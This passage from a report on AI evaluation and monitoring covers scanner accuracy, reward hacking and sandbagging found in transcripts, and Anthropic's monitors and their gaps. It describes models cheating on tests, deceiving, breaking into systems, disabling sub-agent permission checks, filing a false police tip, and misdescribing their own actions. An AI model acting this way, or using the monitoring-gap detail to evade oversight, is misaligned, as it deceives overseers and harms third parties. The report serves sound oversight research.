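Solving for p gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

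p = (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 0.01

This returns the true rate of 1 per cent, but only because the error rates in the example are exact. When cheating is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate has a large effect on the estimate. If the evaluator assumed a false-positive rate of 2.5 per cent, the estimate would be 0.43 per cent, and at 3 per cent it would be negative, which is impossible. The estimate is less sensitive to recall. Assuming a recall of 80 per cent instead of 90 would raise it only to 1.13 per cent.

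An evaluator has to estimate the false-positive rate from labelled transcripts, usually a small number. Suppose the 2 per cent came from a scanner flagging eight of 400 clean transcripts. The true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from about 1 to 4 per cent, and the corrected rate of cheating anywhere from zero to about 2 per cent.

If people can read all 288 flagged transcripts, they can avoid most of this uncertainty. They would confirm 90 real cases, and dividing 90 by the recall of 90 per cent gives an estimate of 100, with no need to know the false-positive rate. If the evaluator had measured recall on 100 known cases, the estimate would range from about 95 to 110. This assumes that the known cases resemble the unknown ones. If the known cases are more obvious, the scanner's recall on the unknown ones is lower and there is more cheating than estimated.

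Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some of the transcripts that the scanner did not flag, to check for missed cases. If a reviewer reads n of these at random and finds no missed cases, the *rule of three* puts the rate of missed cases among unflagged transcripts below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. This is because the chance of finding no cases in n transcripts when the true rate is p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

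Reading 300 transcripts without finding a case puts the rate below about 1 per cent. One per cent of the 9,712 unflagged transcripts is 97, and if the scanner had missed that many, its recall would be only 48 per cent. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, or about ten missed cases, the reviewer would have to read 3,000 transcripts.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer would recognise every case and that the transcripts are independent. Thirty tasks with ten attempts each may provide much less evidence than 300 different tasks, because a shortcut in one task can appear in all ten attempts.

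### Why scanners make mistakes

Vague rubrics are a common cause of scanner errors. Transluce warns that judges read a rubric literally and inconsistently, and often focus on a phrase in a way its writer did not intend. The remedy is to break a concept such as cheating, which most people think they can recognize on sight, into things the judge can check.

Transluce did this for 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). One rubric covers "overselling", where an agent leads the user to believe that work is more complete or better tested than it is. The judge collects the agent's claims about its work and checks each one against the transcript. A claim counts as overselling if the transcript contradicts it, or if the agent says it verified something it never checked. The rubric excludes honest statements of doubt and clearly labelled predictions.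 By this test, the closing message of the `split_bill` run is overselling, because the model's own commands contradict it.

Transluce tried its rubrics on 100 random sessions and rewrote them after checking the cases the judge had marked as severe. It then gave the severe cases to a model from a different company, which had to make the best argument that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to uphold the verdict. Severe cases made up only about 2 per cent of sessions, so even a low false-positive rate could have distorted the results. This second check removes false alarms, but it can't recover a case the first judge missed.

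Unclear test rules sometimes cause false positives. In one hacking test, CAISI told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. A judge that applied the rule as written would flag that download. When CAISI gave several tests clearer instructions, its judges produced fewer false positives.

Long transcripts cause a different kind of error, because language models tend to overlook material in the middle. Transluce notes that a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Evaluators can split it into shorter pieces, send only the tool calls, or have one model summarise it for another, but each method can remove context that the judge needs. If an agent says its work is ready to merge but has skipped a required review, no single piece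 of the transcript shows the omission. Transluce found such omissions difficult to detect because the judge had to check everything, and chose not to measure laziness for similar reasons.

A judge may also share the faults of the model it is judging. Dubois and colleagues cite research showing that language models sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models. A model that would itself have copied the `split_bill` repair may fail to flag the same repair by another model. Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges that each miss 10 per cent of cases independently would all miss the same case only 0.1 per cent of the time, but if their mistakes overlap completely, they could all miss the same 10 per cent. CAISI also used disagreement between judges to find rules in its rubrics that needed rewriting.

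People also disagree about labels. For subjective questions, such as whether a reply is harmful, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several human raters who don't know what the scanner decided, and measuring how often the raters agree. If two careful people often label the same transcript differently, a scanner's perfect agreement with one of them doesn't show that its labels are correct. Transluce's rubric has a "tough call" flag for cases where the arguments on each side are about equally strong, so an evaluator can count those cases separately.

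Even a modest rate of wrong labels can badly distort a measurement. MALT includes 8,229 transcripts that METR presumed to be benign without reviewing them by hand, and METR expects about 6 per cent of those labels to be wrong. If an evaluator treated all of these transcripts as clean, a perfect scanner could appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6 per cent, three times the real rate of the scanner in the worked example. METR avoided this problem by reporting accuracy figures only for reviewed transcripts.

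Accuracy can also fall when the scanning model or the tested model changes. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a prompt that already told the judge what to look for. With the false-positive rate held at 5 per cent, GPT-4.1's recall rose from 36 to 44 per cent, but the recall of a stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, fell from 86 to 58 per cent, possibly because it concentrated on the examples and missed other kinds of cheating. CAISI's judges performed best with concrete examples, but they were also given examples of acceptable behaviour, which may partly explain the difference. An evaluator who changes the scanning model should validate the whole scanner again, as Dubois and colleagues advise.

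When the model being tested is new, evaluators may have few confirmed examples of its misbehaviour, which makes it harder to prepare for. They can create some instead. RAND's *Agentic Mode Guide* describes a tool that inserts a chosen behaviour into existing transcripts, so that evaluators can test whether a judge notices it. Artificial examples may be easier to spot than real ones, however. METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking for MALT, but it had to instruct Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform to get clear cases of sandbagging, and it says many of those cases are obvious.

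METR's judges relied heavily on the model's written reasoning to detect sandbagging, but the reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows in the code. A scanner validated on full reasoning may therefore miss more sandbagging in a new model whose provider supplies only a summary of its reasoning. METR adds that some sandbagging probably leaves no sign in the transcript for a scanner to find.

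## What transcript review has revealed about evaluation results

People who read transcripts have found that some scores were too low and others too high, sometimes on the same test. Some corrections are tiny, but others are large enough to change what a reader would conclude about the model. In one case, the evaluator decided it had no reliable score to report.

### Scores that were too low

In March 2025 Transluce used Docent to search GPT-4o's transcripts from InterCode, a set of tasks that evaluators often use to judge hacking ability. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that the model was trying to use software packages that the test environment lacked. Adding the packages raised the share of tasks it solved from 68.6 to 78 per cent. The model and the tasks stayed the same, so the missing packages probably explain most of the difference. Several later studies found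 faults but did not fix them and rerun the test, so the effect on the score is harder to judge.

In October 2025, UK AISI published *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a review of 6,390 hacking transcripts from nine models that two developers had released between February 2024 and May 2025. The institute scored each model on the share of 71 tasks it solved at least once in ten attempts, and the newest model from each developer solved 55 per cent. Staff read a sample of failed runs, counted the messages and tool calls in every transcript, and then ran keyword searches and a language-model scanner over parts of the collection.

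The message counts exposed the most serious problem. About 30 per cent of the runs by one model, which the institute calls B4, were roughly 800 messages long. In those runs, 95 per cent of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", and it usually entered them through the tool for submitting answers. B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. (The 10 per cent refusal rate in the institute's shorter summary matches a different model, B5.)

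UK AISI did not calculate a corrected score for B4, concluding that it could not tell whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried. If the refusals had been spread evenly across tasks, B4 would still have made about seven real attempts at each one, and a score that required only one success in ten attempts might not have fallen much. But the refusals seem to have clustered on certain tasks. On seven of ten tasks that no model solved, B4 hardly used the command line or Python, so its ten attempts at such a task may have included almost no hacking.

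Other models gave up less openly. On unsolved tasks, 20 to 60 per cent of the messages from three of them were claims that the task was impossible, requests for more information or instructions to the user. Two reasoning models barely used their reasoning mode, although staff had set it to "high". Any of these behaviours could have lowered the scores, but the institute did not test whether a different prompt or scaffold would have helped.

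Faulty marking led to a much larger correction. Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on τ-Bench Airline, which has 50 simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow an airline's policy. They used a strict score, the chance that an agent passes the same task all five times it tries. They looked for faults first in tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then read the transcripts alongside the answer key, without seeing the result, and judged whether each run deserved to pass. The researchers checked each task by hand.

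Researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When the researchers excluded all 25 faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

Those two averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6 per cent on the faulty tasks, which is why removing those tasks nearly doubled the average. The higher figure is a fairer estimate of how agents do on sound tasks, but it does not show how they would have done on repaired versions of the other 25. The researchers also looked for suspiciously hard tasks, so they were less likely to find faults that let agents pass undeservedly, because those faults make a task look easy.

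Scoring errors have also lowered models' scores on other tests. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, by 16 per cent. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, overly narrow limits on numerical answers understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17 per cent.

### Scores that were too high

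CAISI used three language-model judges to search for cheating in transcripts it had collected for other purposes, and people confirmed every case in which cheating had led to a pass. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair old bugs in real software, CAISI examined one attempt by each of five models at each of 498 tasks. OpenAI's o3 passed two tasks after looking up a later version of the code. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five by removing checks or adding special cases that satisfied the tests without fixing the bug. Without those five passes, o4-mini's score would be one percentage point lower.

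On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 found answers online in three runs and o3 in one. Such shortcuts could affect scores more on CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. CAISI's version had only 15 tasks, so one task can change a score by almost seven percentage points, and several models found ways to succeed without exploiting the intended flaw. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it streamed random data to the server until the server stopped responding, and the scorer recorded a success.

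Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model CAISI checked on Cybench tried to guess the hidden text in at least one task, but none guessed correctly. Some models edited the tests on SWE-benchVerified, but this didn't affect their scores because the scorer restores the original tests before marking. Even a few successful cases matter because, as CAISI points out, a loophole puts models that follow the intent of the instructions at a disadvantage.

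Work on newer models has found far more inflation on some tests. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks, with most of the transcripts produced by Claude Opus 4.8. The judge, GPT-5.5, had to cite evidence that the test left a shortcut open, that the agent used it, and that the scorer gave credit for the result. A run did not count as exploiting a shortcut if the agent read a hidden answer file but did not use it in its submission.

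The worst results came from Frontier Science, a set of problems that agents are supposed to work out for themselves. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 made 960 attempts and passed 494. In 331 of those passes, or 67 per cent, the judge found the score misleading, usually because the agent had located the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The agents may not have broken any rules, since searching the web can be a legitimate part of a task. Five of the other benchmarks had no such cases, so the 67 per cent figure is weak evidence about agent tests in general.

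Shao and colleagues could compare scores with and without the shortcut in five cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the differences ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The largest came from a fault in the scorer for a benchmark called WildClawBench, which gave full marks to an empty submission. In another case, a program had to work out which variables in a dataset caused which others, but the test listed the variables in causal order. Using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. The researchers chose these cases because a comparison was possible, so the differences show how much a single fault can inflate a score, not how much scores are inflated on average.

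A flawed test can make a model look more or less capable than it is. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Two scanning models looked for leaked answers, broken tools, guessable tasks and unclear answer formats, and people carried out 742 reviews of transcripts held back for the final test. The reviewers confirmed problems in several widely used benchmarks.

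CORE-Bench had all four flaws. Some tasks ask the agent to run a paper's code and read a label off the resulting graph, but the plotting script already contains the label. Other tasks fail an agent for answering "light blue" when the answer key has "blue". On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4.6 found the later fix for a bug in Django, a web framework, and copied it, including the explanatory comments, much like the model in the invented `split_bill` run. Mohl and colleagues reported the flaws without recalculating any scores, so their study doesn't show whether CORE-Bench overstates or understates agents' abilities.

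### How to count a pass obtained by cheating

After reviewers find cheating, the evaluator has to decide how to score it. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and passes 60, and a review shows that it cheated on 9 of those 60. The evaluator could calculate the score in three obvious ways. The last column of the table applies the same arithmetic to the Frontier Science runs, treating every misleading pass as cheating.

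| Treatment of the cheating runs | Invented example | Frontier Science |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 60 / 100 = 60% | 494 / 960 = 51% |
| Count them as failures | 51 / 100 = 51% | 163 / 960 = 17% |
| Drop them | 51 / 91 = 56% | 163 / 629 = 26% |

In the invented example, the model satisfied the scorer on 60 per cent of tasks, counting passes by any route. Anyone who uses that figure to estimate the skill the test was meant to measure is assuming that the model would have passed all nine tasks honestly.

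The 51 per cent is the share of tasks that the model passed in the intended way. Using it to estimate skill assumes the opposite, that the model would have failed all nine without cheating. A model may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved, and then 51 per cent is too low. Counting cheating as failure has a practical advantage, because a developer then gains nothing from a model that cheats. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* adopts this rule and gives a zero to any run in which the model exploited a loophole.

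The 56 per cent is the success rate on the 91 tasks where the model did not cheat. It is a good estimate for the full test only if the nine dropped tasks were about as hard as the rest. If the model cheated because it was stuck, dropping those tasks removes some of the hardest ones and inflates its score. Models also become harder to compare, because another model may cheat on other tasks, and the two scores would then be based on different sets of tasks.

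If the review caught every case and the other results are sound, the model's score without exploiting loopholes is between 51 and 60 per cent. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the nine tasks would narrow that range. If the model then passed four of them, its score would be 55 per cent. When a rerun is impossible, the evaluator can publish both ends of the range. A nine-point range may be tolerable, but the range for Frontier Science is 34 points wide, from 17 to 51 per cent.

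### The GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

In June 2026 METR faced the same choice in a much more severe form when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

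When METR counted the cheating runs as failures, as it normally does, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would have made it look like an enormous advance.

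The results are so far apart partly because a time horizon is more sensitive than a pass rate. In a pass rate over 100 tasks, each task counts for one percentage point. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the success rate falls to 50%. For a strong model, that length depends largely on the longest tasks, and there are few of them. When METR dropped the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of these tasks.

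METR did not consider any of the three numbers "a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities". It also noted that the wording of the tasks and the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. The cheating rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and another evaluator might have lost fewer runs to cheating.

METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Reading the transcripts had kept METR from publishing a misleading number, but it then had to rely more heavily on evidence from the company whose model it was assessing. OpenAI launched the model on 9 July, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI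 self-improvement. That agrees with METR's view, so there is no sign that the failed measurement changed the outcome.

### How much review misses

A corrected score is only as good as the search behind it. Mohl and colleagues compared their scanners with human graders and estimated how many of the flawed transcripts each one missed:

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed | Both missed |
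|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | 30% | 58% | 25% |
| Unclear answer format | 75% | 55% | 39% |
| Guessable task | 7% | 56% | 7% |
| Broken tool | 26% | 83% | 22% |

These estimates are rough because clear flaws were scarce. For broken tools, the share that both scanners missed could be from none to 55 per cent. The human graders were also an imperfect standard, because they could see the scanners' output while they worked and often had reasonable disagreements. Any flaw they also missed does not appear in the table. The researchers put little effort into tuning the scanners and expect that others could do better.

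Reviewers and scanners miss some flaws, which makes it hard to declare a test sound. Mohl and colleagues calculate that to rule out a flaw rate of 5 per cent or more, an evaluator needs about 75 transcripts in which human reviewers find no flaws, assuming they catch 80 per cent of them. With a scanner that catches half, the number is 120. The calculation is the rule of three adjusted for imperfect recall, 3 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 75. A test that passes this check could still have a flaw rate just under 5 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, that would mean flaws in about 24 of the 498 runs, almost five times the number of passes o4-mini obtained by gaming the tests in CAISI's review.

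Other checks have given better results, though on small samples. On 53 human-labelled Frontier Science transcripts, Shao and colleagues' judge missed 9 of 38 runs in which the agent had copied a solution, and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest runs. The 67 per cent is therefore more likely too low than too high. The judge in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) flagged 10 of the 11 runs that another benchmark's auditors had ruled to be cheating. It missed the other because the crucial script was never recorded, so a better judge would not have helped.

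Reviewers who read transcripts one at a time can also miss problems that appear only when they compare runs, because each run may look normal by itself. DebugML's description of Meerkat, a tool that searches across large collections of transcripts, reports widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Before Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a team at Amazon had reviewed the same 50 tasks and found 24 faulty. The two teams' lists have 20 tasks in common. If only those 20 count as faulty, 40 per cent of the test is unsound, rather than half. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33.

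UK AISI now reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed tried to cheat on the institute's hacking tests at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The institute treats such rates as minimums. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated its published scores.

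A model's own account of its behavior is a poor substitute for checking what it did. When UK AISI questioned models about runs in which they had tried to cheat, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention the cheating in their chain of thought either. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, uses the agent's commands as evidence instead of either source. Language-model reviewers read every run, but an exploit counts only when the commands show its purpose, and a person checks each finding. The published audit data also list eleven borderline cases that the reviewers decided not to count, so readers who disagree can add them back.

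A fall in detected cheating may not mean that models cheat less. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that training had taught them to avoid detection.

### Better scores or better decisions

None of these studies compared the decisions people made with and without transcript review. The studies counted faults and sometimes corrected scores. There is some evidence that the findings changed what evaluators did. UK AISI limited its claims about B4, and the developers of CVE-Bench closed several loopholes. Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every passing run on its leaderboard. The rule does not cover failed runs, so it will help outsiders find undeserved passes but not undeserved failures.

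In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 using automated checks and a language-model judge, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents but hardly changed the agents' order (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order). A business choosing the best agent would probably have made the same choice from the faulty test, but a government asking whether any agent had passed a fixed danger threshold might have got a different answer.

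Transcripts can also reveal differences that matter to a buyer between agents with similar scores. On 13 of the sound τ-Bench tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. The researchers expect agents that give in this way to do badly with real customers, but they did not study any in deployment.

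Review also costs money that an evaluator could spend on more tasks or more attempts. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few transcripts closely yields more information than extra runs and costs less. That is plausible for a test like τ-Bench Airline, where repeating a task with a wrong answer key would only have produced the same wrong mark. For a test with few faults, extra attempts might be the better use of the money, but nobody has yet compared the two on the same budget.

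## How AI companies monitor records and act on warnings

Besides test runs, AI companies have to monitor a large volume of model activity in training and in staff's everyday work. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

A *blocking* monitor checks an action before it happens and can stop it. An *offline* monitor checks the record afterwards, so it can only help people repair the damage and prevent it from happening again. Anthropic has described its offline system in some detail, including several of its faults.

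### From a flag to a human reader

In an April 2026 alignment risk update, Anthropic described two monitors, both built on Claude Opus 4.6, that check most employees' use of AI agents. The output monitor receives only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. For the most common scaffolds, it checks every reply that contains extended reasoning. The full-context monitor also receives the instructions and tool results given to the agent. It checks a quarter of the steps in which agents on those scaffolds take an action, 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and everything the output monitor flags.

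Most flags never reach a person. A second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm, removing about 95 per cent of the full-context monitor's flags. Another tool summarises what is left and picks out the most worrying actions. Researchers then read about 50 runs a week and pass on any that need more attention.

Anthropic tested the second stage once, and only for the full-context monitor, by adding five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic. Four reached the reviewers. Staff regularly change the filters without checking whether the new versions miss more. In at least one real failure, the monitor flagged two occasions when Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage dropped both, probably because it concentrated on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

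This system did not cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning, which had its own monitors. Anthropic kept logs of nearly all these runs, so it could search them later if it had reason to. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admitted that this left a gap. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

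By then Anthropic had learned that its models had broken into real systems during security tests, and it had added a monitor to its own tests. When a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic put a modified version, designed to avoid rewarding the model for evading the monitor, into higher-risk training. It also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

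OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

### Who decides what happens next

Anthropic staff report strange behaviour on the company's Slack, then decide how much effort to put into investigating it. According to the April update, a major problem such as reward hacking is more likely to get a dedicated team, while a rare failure with no clear route to serious harm is less likely to be investigated. Staff may then undo the damage, look for similar cases, add a safeguard, change the training or tell the public. This part of the update sets out no severity scale or deadline, and it names nobody with the authority to stop a model. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not evaluated how well these investigations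 work. It expects them to catch blatant misbehaviour, but perhaps not subtler kinds.

Anthropic's judgements of particular cases give some idea of how it grades severity. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four break-ins by Claude models. Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned, but noted that the models had kept to the exercise they were given, had not coordinated with other copies of Claude and had not tried to hide what they did. Those are sensible things to ask about the model, but the owner of a system that Claude broke into would also want to know what it had read or changed. A grade based on the model's conduct therefore can't settle how serious the incident was for other people.

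Anthropic has stopped or reversed its own work several times in response to warnings. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview. The model had started leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had been adding excessive caveats to win a reward meant for honesty. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments as faulty, and reinstated those only after repairing them. After the July incidents it paused outside security tests of unreleased models, and paused higher-risk training for several weeks. The August post does not identify who made these decisions or what evidence would have been enough to trigger them.

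Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. An outside assessor could check these decisions by rereading a random sample of dismissed warnings, since company staff have little reason to look at them again.

Sometimes the right people never hear about a warning. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages in late May 2026 but nobody escalated the significance of this. Weeks later, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The letter also presses Anthropic on its own rules for when staff must tell company leaders, affected parties and the government about an incident.

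### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web tool.

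In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders through a form on a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The delay probably came from the monitoring gap that Anthropic had described in August. If a company checks only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact, a false tip can go unnoticed until someone searches for that kind of action. This is an inference from how the monitoring worked, and it would explain only part of the two months, which also include the time Anthropic took to tell the police. Better monitoring would shorten the time to detection, and a firm deadline for notifying the people affected would shorten the time between detection and notification.

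Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency involved and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension should prevent a repeat during those tests, but it does not help the company notice unintended actions when its staff use Claude day to day. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. This is hard for outsiders to check because the company did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

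### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had broken the story earlier that day. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October.

The evidence came from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. The Journal's report, summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), also described failures to follow instructions. These results are more worrying because OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working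 without human help, so people would have been checking its work less often.

Jain describes the direction of the results but not their size. To judge the decision, an outsider would need to know what the bar was, how far short the model fell, and whether the transcripts supported the test scores. The same information would help in judging GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Astra may have cleared a bar that its predecessor missed, but its release is not evidence that it did.

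Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that the company seems to have made it alone. He argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI was probably best placed to act quickly, since it had the model and the test records. But it would also have been the one deciding if the evidence had been less clear and the pressure to launch greater.

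A company can still use a model internally after cancelling its release. Jain said that OpenAI's safety aim covers the models it uses internally as well as those it releases. Internal monitoring of a shelved model matters as long as staff can still run it.

### Three measures of a monitoring system

*Coverage* is the share of a model's work that a monitor reads. Sampling rates can understate it, because a monitor that samples a later step also sees the earlier conversation that the agent resends. If the monitor picks steps at random at rate s, and there are k steps from a bad action to the end of the run, counting the action itself, then

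chance of seeing the action = 1 − (1 − s)^k

At Anthropic's 25 per cent rate, the monitor has a 25 per cent chance of reading an action taken in the last step and a 94 per cent chance of reading one followed by nine more steps. At the 0.2 per cent rate, the chance is 2 per cent over ten steps and 18 per cent over 100. These figures assume that the scaffold does not replace the action with a summary in later steps. Even if the monitor reads the action, it may not recognise it as a problem.

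Average monitoring coverage can hide the most important gaps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of it, says that roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds reached the full-context monitor at some point. It also describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

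*Time to detection* runs from the moment something goes wrong until the company recognises it. The time the company then takes to respond, or to tell the people affected, needs a separate measure. Anthropic's disclosures allow rough figures for four cases, two of which were failures of its own safeguards and not of a model:

| What happened | When it began | Time until Anthropic noticed |
|---|---|---|
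| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system during a test | January 2026 | About seven months |
| Traffic from human-feedback vendors ran without its biological-misuse filter | May 2025 | About eleven months |
| Contractors used an improperly obtained key to reach Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About two weeks |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false police tip | July 2026 | Up to two months, including the time taken to report it |

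In the contractors' case, Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all the delay was in detection. In the vendors' case, the setting that turned off the filter also turned off the log of its warnings. This affected about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

These four cases became public because something had gone wrong, so they probably took longer than average to detect. An average over every case the company has found would be too low, because it leaves out cases that nobody has noticed yet. That average can also rise as monitoring improves. Anthropic's first search for break-ins, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January case, which staff came across in August while preparing records for METR. A less thorough company would never have found that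 case, and its average detection time would have looked better.

The share of warnings that lead to action depends heavily on which warnings are counted. In April, Anthropic's full-context monitor was flagging about 1 per cent of the traffic it checked, and the second stage kept about 5 per cent of those flags. At those rates, 100,000 monitored exchanges would produce 1,000 flags, of which 50 would remain after the second stage. Suppose staff acted on ten of those 50, an invented figure because the monitoring section of the update does not give the real one. The share would be 20 per cent of the remaining flags but only 1 per cent of the original flags.

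If only a small share of warnings lead to anything, the monitor may be raising too many false alarms, or staff may be dismissing real ones. A small share may also be acceptable in a search designed to miss as little as possible. After finding the January break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review. The search turned up the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Almost none of the warnings led to anything, but the search gave Anthropic much better grounds for thinking it had not missed another break-in.

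The April update reports coverage most fully of the three measures, giving sampling rates and the main exclusions. It gives some of the information needed to calculate the share of warnings that lead to action, but no figures for time to detection. It also reports that, in tests on known bad transcripts, the output monitor flagged 72 per cent of a set of artificial examples of misaligned reasoning, and the full-context monitor did better on most of its tests. A METR staff member who spent three weeks testing the system adversarially found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

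METR has also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

### Models that recognise a test

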